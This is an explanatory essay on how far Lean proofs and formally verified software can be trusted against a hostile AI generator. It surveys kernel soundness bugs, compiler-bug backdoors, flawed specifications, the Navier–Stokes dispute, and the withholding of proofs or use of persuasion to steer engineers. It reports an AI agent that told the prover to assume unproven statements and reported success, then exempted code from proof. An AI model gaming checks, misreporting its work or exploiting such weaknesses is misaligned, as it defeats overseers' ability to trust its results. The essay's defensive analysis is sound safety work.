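*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem in which Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the bug. The fault was in how the kernel handles nested types. For example, a tree is a nested type if each of its nodes holds a list of smaller trees, because its definition then refers to itself inside another type, the list. The kernel checks such a definition by temporarily rewriting it in a simpler form.

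A type can also have a parameter that none of its contents use. The rewriting dropped these parameters before the kernel checked them, so a proof could put a meaningless expression in one and use it later to derive False. Lean's outer layer would have caught the expression in ordinary source text, but Kumar's proof used code that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated fault. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The proof put a meaningless expression of this kind where the official kernel didn't check, and the old nanoda accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

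On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could be exploited even against Comparator, and urges anyone who checks hostile proofs to update nanoda as well.

Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found at about the same time, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the discoveries were close together because models had recently become good enough to find both bugs.

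### Other bugs that AI found in 2026

Other results from 2026 fit Breitner's explanation. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published the disproof, Lean's developers released a fix for a different soundness bug in the kernel. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator already protected against it.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz one. Two of the five could get past Comparator if the user relied on Lean's kernel alone. Eleven days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) announced fixes for three more soundness bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

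One of these bugs involved how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. The check sometimes misses an equality. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that it had already found equal. If a had matched b and b had matched c, it would accept that a equals c, even where a direct check would have failed. The result therefore depended on the order of earlier checks. A proof could use this inconsistency to derive False, and an OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits.

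Another bug involved extracting data from proofs. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so nothing may extract data from a proof. Otherwise someone could prove 0 = 1 by extracting the numbers from two proofs of one statement, one built from 0 and the other from 1. The kernel blocks extraction from values it identifies as proofs, but it couldn't determine whether some expressions were proofs, and it treated those as ordinary data instead of rejecting them.

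The third bug was in the software that runs the kernel. Lean counts how many places use each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The 32-bit counter could overflow, which let a proof corrupt memory that was still in use. The attack needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

The table shows whether nanoda would have caught the false proofs.

| Fault in Lean | Date of fix | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
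|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters in nested types (Collatz) | 28 July | Only an older version, through a separate bug |
| Order-dependent equality test | 21 August | No |
| Failure to recognise a proof | 21 August | Yes |
| Overflowing counter | 21 August | No |

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) stresses that Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input. Mathematicians writing ordinary proofs would not run into them, which helps explain why years of normal use had not exposed them. But training against a verifier can reward a generator for finding such input.

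*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case that looked just as alarming but was much less serious. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the company found a very short false proof that received Lean's check marks. The proof used a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. The proof derived a contradiction from these two results.

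To use the compiled answer, the proof has to run machine code and assume the result is right. Lean records this assumption as an extra axiom, so it lists four axioms for the false proof instead of the standard three. A careful user would notice the fourth axiom, and Comparator would reject the proof unless the user had permitted it. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault about three hours after the report and the mismatch within five days.

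### Why a second checker helps less against a search

Running two kernels protects very well against accidents, because unrelated faults will very rarely let the same invalid proof past both. But a generator can study both programs and attack them one at a time. If finding a fault takes a million attempts per kernel, finding one in each takes about two million, plus the work of combining the exploits in one proof. A third kernel adds another million attempts rather than multiplying the total by a million.

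The Collatz disproof shows that faults in two kernels can be combined. The official kernel ignored one position in the proof, so that position could hold whatever was needed to fool nanoda. Not every pair of faults can be combined this easily, because an exploit for one kernel may contain something that the other correctly rejects. The generator then has to start again. All the faults must also be unpatched at the same time, so frequent updates make the attack harder.

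Kernels can also share faults, as nanoda and the official kernel did when they failed to recognise a proof. Sometimes this happens because one kernel's code is based on another's. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the Collatz fault because its author adapted that part from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is not really an independent implementation. Kernels with no common code can still go wrong in the same place if the logic there is hard to implement.

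Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026 and tests them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, but six other entries accepted the same invalid proof about a nested type. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of closely related programs. A perfect score doesn't show that a checker would resist a capable generator, because the tests are based largely on known tricks and the generator would look for new ones.

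Users can make it harder for the generator to find a fault to exploit by keeping one checker secret. The generator could not practise on that checker, though it might still exploit a fault that all the checkers share. Users can also store each proof and check it again whenever someone improves a checker. Finding a faulty proof late does little damage if it only supports a mathematical theorem, but a harmful program may already have been running for months by then.

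### Smaller and verified kernels

The bugs of 2026 were mistakes in programs, and none showed that Lean's logic is inconsistent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites an earlier proof that this logic is consistent if a slightly strengthened form of standard set theory is consistent. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel for speed, adding built-in arithmetic on large numbers, nested types and direct access to the fields of a structure.

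The attacks of 2026 repeatedly exploited these additions. Hanson's forged number used the arithmetic, and the Collatz disproof used nested types. Nanoda's old fault and the failure to recognise a proof both involved access to fields. A kernel without such features would have fewer places to attack. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof system, has about 500 lines, compared with about 8,000 for Lean's. But it does almost no computation itself, so a calculation that Lean's kernel does directly becomes a long chain of small logical steps. A simpler design also doesn't guarantee soundness. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

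A more ambitious remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Candle, which Kumar helped to write, is a verified version of HOL Light, but it can't check Lean proofs. Lean4lean is meant to be a verified checker for Lean. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel. Lean4lean can check all of Mathlib and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

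Carneiro calls inductive types, which include nested types, the largest remaining gap in the theory behind lean4lean's verification. The Collatz fault was in this gap, so the partial correctness proof could not have revealed it. Even a complete proof would still need to be checked, and because it is written in Lean, a generator that could prove False in Lean could also "prove" that a faulty checker is correct. People should therefore check the proof with a different system, or finish it before they let a hostile generator contribute.

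Lean's developers have added defences that don't require knowing about a bug in advance. The kernel now checks the rules it generates for each new type, and it no longer computes numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes. Breitner has written a tool that translates inductive types into simpler ones and checks the result, and it caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

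The two specialists who warned about training on Lean agree that AI systems will find more soundness bugs and use them to cheat. They disagree about whether people would notice, and in September 2026 they bet $256 on it. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity. The first bettor wins if, within a year, all of the following happen:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
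- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, for instance because it seems to settle an important question.
- The proof turns out to be flawed, through either a subtly wrong statement or a fault in Lean.
- Finding the flaw takes at least 48 hours.

The first bettor, who has worked in both security and formal methods, thinks models are improving fast enough for some of their cheats to get past expert reviewers. This bettor notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean bugs in a deliberate search or found some while trying to cheat. The bettor has also learned from security work that attackers use effects nobody has modelled. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change. A harmless-looking proof might corrupt the checker's memory in a similar way.

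The second bettor, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, relies on the many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. Whatever tricks the source files contain, a soundness exploit has to reach the kernel through the exported text, which cannot run code. Experts can load that text into a clean copy of Lean and examine every definition in it. If someone rewrites the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source text, Lean immediately reports an error. Code that interferes with elaboration also has to call distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. The people who reviewed Kumar's proof discovered the cheat, and so did Claude.

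But the second bettor worries about small exploits buried in enormous proofs, now that AI can write 100 million lines. The same bettor admits having thought less about misleading statements than about faults in Lean. The bet is open until September 2027, and no publicly known proof had met its terms by early December 2026.

Even if the second bettor wins, we will learn little about ordinary software. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts within hours, and many of them suspect a trick from the start. A proof that a compression library works would surprise nobody, so a false one might go unexamined for years. Users of verified software would need to run the experts' inspections automatically on every proof. The second bettor thinks the simplest inspection, writing each definition back out as source text and checking whether Lean accepts it, would be easy to automate.

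## What lies between the proven program and the running one

Even if the checker is sound and the proof is valid, the theorem is about a mathematical description of the program. In Lean's logic, a list of bytes has no address and can be any length. On a real machine, the list takes up part of a limited memory, and other software has to put it there.

Several layers separate the program described in the proof from the one that runs. If the proof tool cannot read the program's language, a translator converts the code into one it can. A compiler turns the code into machine instructions. The runtime, which is support code supplied with the language, reserves memory and reads files. Most programs also call libraries that nobody has verified. The operating system loads the program and gives it access to files and networks, and the hardware executes the instructions. A fault in any of these layers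 can make the running program misbehave even though the theorem remains true.

### Attacking a proven compression library

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes a thorough attack in April 2026 on lean-zip, the verified version of zlib. Lean-zip's main theorem at the time was that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data smaller than one gigabyte and at every compression level.

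Kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so the attacker would not learn the code was verified and give up early. A Claude agent then attacked the library overnight with 16 fuzz-testing programs, which ran 105,823,818 trials in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 exploit files based on known weaknesses in zlib.

The agent found no memory faults in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one.

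The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. The malicious file lists the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 makes the total wrap around to 23. The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then allows a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space, which can overwrite the memory beyond it. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this fault.

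The other fault was in the parser that unpacks ZIP archives. When a file's stated content size was several exabytes, the parser tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The standard unzip program first compares the stated size with the file's actual size.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which covers only the compression and decompression functions. Nobody had proved anything about the archive parser. The runtime is C++ code that every Lean proof assumes is correct, and in Lean's logic allocating an array always succeeds. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker can send any file.

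### Where testers found bugs in verified software

Earlier searches had found bugs in much the same places. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

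One of these compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its machine code behaves as the C source prescribes. Its mistranslations came from an unverified part that interprets the C source before the proven stages begin. Two further bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out a 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce a number that didn't fit, which the next tool in the chain rejected. Tests that took about six years of processor time found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, although all the other compilers had bugs in their optimisation stages.

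In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Most of the bugs they found were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. One system used line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them in clients' data, so a client could insert extra commands. The same system deleted its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistake in the verified protocols, but one verified function crashed when a server fell 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not account for stack memory.

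Newer cryptographic software has a worse record. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports an audit of the libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. A byte-order mistake in unverified code caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Other errors were in the formal specifications and proofs themselves, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how data is stored.

| Software | Bugs in unverified code | Bugs in specifications, models or proofs | Bugs in verification tools |
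|---|---|---|---|
| Lean-zip | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CompCert (wrong code only) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped develop libcrux, replied to the recent bug reports in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), writing that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. By June, Kobeissi's list included the four errors in verified specifications and proofs. Bhargavan also reported on nine years of HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers had twice found errors in its specifications, but users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany 135,000 generated lines.

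### What AI-written security software still relies on

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, gives an unusually full list of what must be right besides the proofs. AI agents wrote nearly all of a collection of about 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada designed for verification. The collection includes encryption routines and a messaging client. The prover established all 49,280 statements it was given, though for most modules these show only that the code never fails with errors such as overflows. Philipp's trust base has five parts:

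- **The standard.** The specification must match the published standard. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof passed, but the first encrypted message exchanged with OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure connections, failed.
- **Side channels.** Tools tested whether running time depends on secrets, but nobody proved that it doesn't.
- **Unmodelled parts.** Random numbers and network connections come from code outside SPARK. The prover checks how the program calls this code, but not what the code does.
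- **The compiler.** The proofs concern the source, and the compiler that translates it is unverified.
- **The supply chain.** The build tools, their dependencies and the test data must be sound. So must the tests, and an agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

An agent can also reduce what the proof covers. When one agent could not prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof instead. An automatic ban on exemptions was impractical because some code, such as the network connections, needs them. A hostile generator would have good reason to put its harmful code in the exempt parts.

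### Correct code that triggers a fault

Ordinary programs rarely run into compiler bugs. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) measured how often this happens on zkVMs, systems that produce a cryptographic proof that a compiled program ran correctly. They built 13 existing programs with and without each of 48 known bugs that make the Rust compiler produce wrong code on one popular zkVM. The two builds were identical in 447 of the 552 comparisons that worked. In the other 105, they differed only in layout or gave the same results on every input tried.

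Tan and colleagues then asked an AI agent to trigger such bugs on purpose, using small changes that looked like ordinary improvements and left the behaviour of the source code unchanged. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. Most of these changes made the program fail on valid input, but four produced wrong results, and one of those made an Ethereum client reject a valid block.

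One change was to a photo editor that stores a brightness adjustment as a number from −128 to 127. Negating −128 should give 128, which doesn't fit, so the result wraps around to −128. The new code relied on this wraparound to recognise −128 and send it to the old routine. The faulty compiler assumed that negation never wraps around, so the check missed −128. The editor then returned the photo without darkening it, but the zkVM would have certified that it was darker.

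A generator can exploit any expression whose value on the machine differs from its mathematical value. It writes a program that does its job if the expression has the mathematical value and does harm otherwise. The prover can then show that the harmful branch never runs, even though it does on the machine. Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr built such a program in *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs* by modifying sudo, which decides who may act as a computer's administrator. Version 3.3 of the Clang compiler got one small piece of arithmetic wrong, and their change used this error to let any user become administrator. They used a formal tool to prove the altered source equivalent to the original.

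The same trick works in other layers. The false theorem that Trail of Bits found relied on a Lean function whose compiled version didn't match its logical definition, and proving the theorem required an extra axiom. A harmful program could exploit the mismatch without that axiom, because its proof could use the logical definition while the running program used the compiled version. For the translation layer, Kobeissi (2026) built five examples of cryptographic code with hidden security gaps in *Verification Facade*. All five passed their tests and went through a translator from Rust to a proof language without a warning.

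The attackers in these studies had to make a small malicious patch look harmless to human reviewers. A generator writes the whole program, perhaps for users who never read it, and can test its tricks on the real compiler during the search. It may also know of bugs that nobody has reported. A generator needs only one success, even if most attempts fail as they did in the zkVM study, where the agent succeeded with only 12 of the 366 combinations of project and bug it tried.

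### How far people can verify each layer

The most mature verified layer is the compiler. CompCert handles almost all of C on four families of processor, and in March 2026 it qualified for use in a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. Long before that, John Regehr had run two million random programs through it without finding a mistranslation. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) identifies places where errors could remain, including the models of C and of the processor, and the way the compiler calls outside algorithms.

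No verified compiler exists for Rust, which still lacks a complete formal definition. Tan and colleagues suggest translation validation, which checks a single compilation instead of the whole compiler. Proving the machine code itself correct also removes the need to trust the compiler. Claude's proofs for open-source libraries were about machine code, as were Amazon's for its cryptographic routines.

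Where neither is available, users can build the program with two compilers and compare the results as it runs. Cadar, Pina and Regehr used this method to defeat the sudo backdoor. It works well against accidental errors, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on a random program. But a generator that can trigger a bug in each compiler can write a harmful branch that runs if either of two calculations comes out wrong. Each compiler gets a different one wrong, so both builds run the branch and their results agree. Rewriting the code before compiling it could disrupt this attack. Regehr's *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors* advises software maintainers to consider doing this with patches they receive.

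The build tools may already be corrupt. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, showed that a malicious compiler can insert its back door into every new version of itself, even when the source code is clean. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar attack through strip, a tool that removes unneeded data from finished programs. One malicious copy of strip among the files used to build the Linux distribution NixOS reproduced itself and altered other programs. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) offers a test for compilers. Users compile the suspect compiler's source with a different compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the final output is identical to the suspect compiler, that compiler matches its source, though the source could still contain ordinary bugs.

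Progress on libraries is uneven. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no new memory-safety holes, but the work did find some wrong arithmetic results. Ho and colleagues found a routine in SymCrypt's Rust code that could overwrite part of its own output, which could corrupt data used by two post-quantum algorithms. Rust code that connects to older code has many more bugs to find. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes AI agents that found 225 cases of undefined behaviour in such code, meaning that the language no longer guarantees what the program does.

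Users can run the program on a small verified kernel such as seL4, or avoid a general-purpose operating system altogether. Philipp's messaging client runs directly on Muen, a small kernel that keeps programs apart. Most software needs far more from its operating system than these kernels provide, and device drivers and file systems need proofs of their own.

The processor beneath all of this can also make errors. Some Pentium chips sold in the early 1990s calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A generator could have exploited this by hiding a harmful branch that ran only when the division gave the wrong answer. Engineers can verify a chip's design against a model of its instructions, but the model usually omits physical effects such as Rowhammer.

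A zkVM could reduce the need to trust the chip, because a computer that made a mistake could not produce a valid cryptographic proof of the wrong result. Users could check the proof on a different machine. But these proofs take a lot of computation to produce, and proof systems have bugs too. Tan and colleagues cite the payment protocol Payy, which lost about $1.9 million in September 2026 because of a bug in its proof system.

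## Whether the generator can steer the people who choose the specifications

Even if the compiler, the runtime and the chip all work correctly, a proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification. A generator that can influence the specification doesn't need to attack anything that checks or runs the program. People may misstate what they want, and the generator may exploit the mistake. They may ask an AI system to write the specification. Or they may write it themselves but choose what to request next based on which earlier requests succeeded.

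### Three ways to get one line wrong

Suppose a bank wants a function that handles withdrawals. The function takes the balance b and the requested amount a, both non-negative whole numbers, and returns the new balance r. If the account holds enough money, r should be b − a. Otherwise r should be b. Each line of the table is a misformalisation of this rule.

| Formal statement, for every b and a | Functions that satisfy it |
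|---|---|
| a ≤ b and r = b − a | None, because a request for 50 from a balance of 30 makes the first half false |
| if a < 0, then r = b − a | All, because no amount is negative |
| if a ≤ b, then r = b − a | Any that handles affordable requests correctly, whatever it does with the others |

The first mistake only wastes time, since nobody can prove that a program meets an impossible specification. The second produces a vacuous specification, which rules nothing out, so a function that emptied every account would pass. The third produces a specification that looks reasonable but doesn't require the function to refuse excessive requests. Most programmers would refuse them anyway, but a hostile generator could write a function that sets the balance to zero whenever a customer asks for too much, and prove that it meets the specification.

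Careful people make such mistakes often. The benchmark *CLEVER* (2025) contains 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a specification that people wrote in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited it with three AI systems in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* and found arguably wrong specifications for 80 of the problems. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 15 cases the specification used "and" in place of "if … then", the mistake in the table's first line. Another 12 mistakes came from the order in which Lean applies its operators, and 21 came from misreading the English.

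Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the AI systems wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification.

Impossible specifications are easier to catch, because a prover can try to refute them. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models working on the Verina benchmark could either prove a program correct or prove that no program could meet the specification. All but one of the models proved 12 specifications impossible, and the remaining model proved 11 impossible.

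### When an AI system writes the specification

AI systems have become good at writing specifications from English descriptions. In 2025, the best systems tested on CLEVER solved one of the 161 problems from start to finish, which included writing a specification provably equivalent to the human one. In the audit, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 59 by the same criterion, with better tools and more time. Sosso and colleagues also counted specifications that were valid readings of the English, whether or not they matched the human version. Over several attempts, Claude wrote a valid one for 159 problems, or 98.8%. The AI systems judged validity themselves, and the researchers inspected Claude's judgements.

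Many of the mismatches came from errors in the human specifications. But for 13 problems, the human specification was sound and Claude's was a different, equally defensible reading. Most of these disagreements concerned inputs at the edge of the permitted range, like the bank's overdrafts. When the researchers asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 problems, it produced 290 candidates. A hostile system that drafts specifications could pick whichever reading suited it without contradicting its instructions.

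Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can mislead. CLEVER requires a proof that any program meeting one specification on all inputs also meets the other, and vice versa. If no program can meet either specification, the two count as equivalent even if they have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

Other studies measure whether AI-written specifications are useful to a prover. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports that its specifications were strong enough to complete 604 of 811 verification targets, taken from real projects and small competition programs. Completing a target does not show that the specification captures what the user wanted.

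All these figures measure honest errors, since nobody had asked the models to plant flaws or given them a reason to. Claude's mistakes were mostly missing constraints, which are also what a saboteur would choose, so a constraint left out on purpose could easily pass for an oversight.

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls translating what people mean into a formal statement "intent formalization". One way to check the translation is to test the statement against examples. For a balance of 100 and a withdrawal of 30, the bank's specification should accept 70 as the new balance and reject 69. The table's third line passes this test. For a balance of 30 and a withdrawal of 50, the specification should accept 30 and reject 0, but the third line accepts both. This second test reveals the gap, but only if the tester thinks to try an overdraft.

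Li and colleagues applied the idea to their tasks from 108 software libraries. They checked that each specification allowed the original library's behaviour, then altered the behaviour and checked that the specification rejected the altered versions. Finally, they used a language model to look for trivial or irrelevant specifications. This works well for existing software, but a new program has no original to check the specification against.

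Tests also miss a lot. An earlier study that ran automatic tests on CLEVER's specifications flagged 18 of them, compared with the 80 that the audit found. Tests would almost certainly miss an exception that a saboteur had added for a single amount, but anyone who read that line would notice it. Users therefore need to read specifications as well as test them.

A second AI system can help people review the specifications. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 between them found fault with 77 of the 81 CLEVER entries that Claude's audit had marked as defective. This suggests that AI review can catch honest mistakes, but a saboteur would look for flaws that the reviewing models overlook.

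### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most prominent case of a checked proof that may have answered the wrong question is about how liquids and gases move, which the Navier–Stokes equations describe. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that solutions to the equations can break down, with a Lean version. About ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and formalising it took another 17, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). But the fluid in this proof is driven by an outside force that follows a contrived formula unlike anything in nature. Most experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong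 Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026).

The proof does answer the question as written. Clay's official statement, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, offers four ways to win the prize, and two of them allow an outside force. Within ten days of OpenAI's announcement, three other mathematicians proved that its method cannot work without an outside force.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, proved blowup without a force, so both questions have an answer. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their approach, which builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact one lies nearby. Alpöge and Buckmaster also released a Lean version, although a data file needed to check one step was still to follow, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number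 puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) defended an unhurried evaluation and announced no award.

It would be unfair to call this a trick by the AI, because two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had worked on the version with a force for years, and Córdoba points out that all known fluids are subject to some force. Still, even without a hostile generator, a statement written by a leading expert and public for 26 years allowed a proof of something that most of the field found less interesting.

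A second dispute is over whether OpenAI's written paper matches its Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two diverge. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

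A system that revises its translation of a proof until Lean accepts it can repair or replace the original argument. In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The English explanation supplied with a program may describe something other than what the proof establishes, so users have to review the formal statement itself. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. No automatic translator can therefore be perfect for every text, but people can still check a particular statement.

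### Steering a project by withholding proofs

A generator can influence a project by withholding a proof it has found, so that people ask for something else. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this strategic non-cooperation. It is possible even if people write every specification perfectly and see only whether each proof passed.

Suppose engineers designing the software for a hospital's infusion pumps make ten decisions in a row. For each, they ask for a proof that their preferred option is safe, and switch to an alternative if they don't get one. The next request depends on what they chose. Ten yes-or-no results lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible designs.

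One of these designs may have a weakness that no specification covers. If every design were equally likely, the engineers would arrive at it once in 1,024 projects on average. A generator that can prove every request can lead them to it every time by withholding the right proofs. If three of the requests have no valid proof, those three results are fixed, and the generator can choose among only 2⁷ = 128 designs. No false proof passes the checker, and each refusal looks like an ordinary failure on a hard problem.

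The generator gains more influence by choosing when to deliver proofs. If each of ten proofs can arrive early, late or never, and the engineers react differently in each case, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories. Engineers who fail to get a proof may also relax the requirement. If the generator withheld the proof of the bank's full rule, they might next ask it to prove a version that omits overdrafts.

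A generator that seeks only the reward for each request would not give up that reward by withholding a valid proof. A generator would refuse strategically only if it had aims beyond the current request, or if its training rewarded a series of requests together.

A fixed deadline, as in Christiano's scheme, reduces the 59,049 histories to 1,024, but the engineers have to wait until the deadline even for easy proofs. With a deadline of six weeks per request, ten requests take more than a year. A proof that needed one more day also counts as a failure.

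The engineers could also commit in advance to a plan that makes each request depend on earlier results. A full plan for ten steps contains up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 requests. The generator can still choose among the 1,024 endings, so the plan protects the engineers only if they have examined every ending and would accept any of them. They also give up the chance to use what they learn during the project. According to the essay, this could be a severe handicap for people who can't work out in advance how to reach their goal.

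Using different AI systems on the same problem makes refusal less effective, because a valid proof from any of them is enough. If other systems can prove the requests at eight of the ten steps, the hostile one controls only two results, so it can choose among only four designs. But the engineers have to pay for every system, and weaker systems will tend to fail on the hardest requests, where the engineers need help most. Equally strong systems might all withhold the same proofs, even without communicating, as Christiano's critics feared.

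The essay also suggests giving different systems problems of different estimated difficulty, to spot systems that refuse. People would need to predict difficulty well, which forecasters failed to do for the Riemann hypothesis. A more practical test is to ask for either a proof or a refutation, as in *WybeCoder*. If a system usually supplies one or the other, people will notice when it supplies neither, although some requests are too hard to settle.

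### Persuasion

Engineers will often want to discuss a specification with the generator, for instance to ask whether they have forgotten a case. The generator can then try to persuade them, which it could not do if it returned only proofs.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models talked to almost 77,000 people about 707 political issues. The most persuasive configuration moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

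*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) describes a smaller experiment, in which 1,242 people were paid to take part in an online quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for human persuaders who were paid for success.

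These results apply only loosely to experts who write specifications. The participants were members of the public in short conversations, whereas an engineer can test a claim, spend a week on it and ask colleagues. But an engineer may work with the same system for months, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the experiments. Software specifications also lend themselves to dense factual argument. A claim such as "the overdraft case can't arise, because another part of the program checks the balance first" sounds authoritative and could take days to verify in a large system. Neither experiment measured how often an expert would accept such a claim.

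### Whether public review is enough

Advocates of verified software can reply that a specification is much shorter than the program and proof it governs, and that if the owners publish it, anyone can read it, so a generator would have to mislead every reader. The best example is the Riemann hypothesis, whose one-line statement was already in Mathlib. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed within a day that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

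The review of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was slower. As of 20 September, twelve days after the release, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no announcement that anyone outside the company had confirmed that the Lean statements matched Clay's. Leonardo de Moura later said, in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the Lean community had run the proof through their own checkers and it had passed. That confirms the proof, but a checker cannot establish whether the statement is the one people meant.

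CLEVER is harder to reconcile with the reply. Its specifications were short, public and written by people who knew Lean, yet about half of them were arguably wrong a year after publication. Few people had a reason to read them closely, whereas an unusually large number have had a reason to read the Riemann hypothesis closely.

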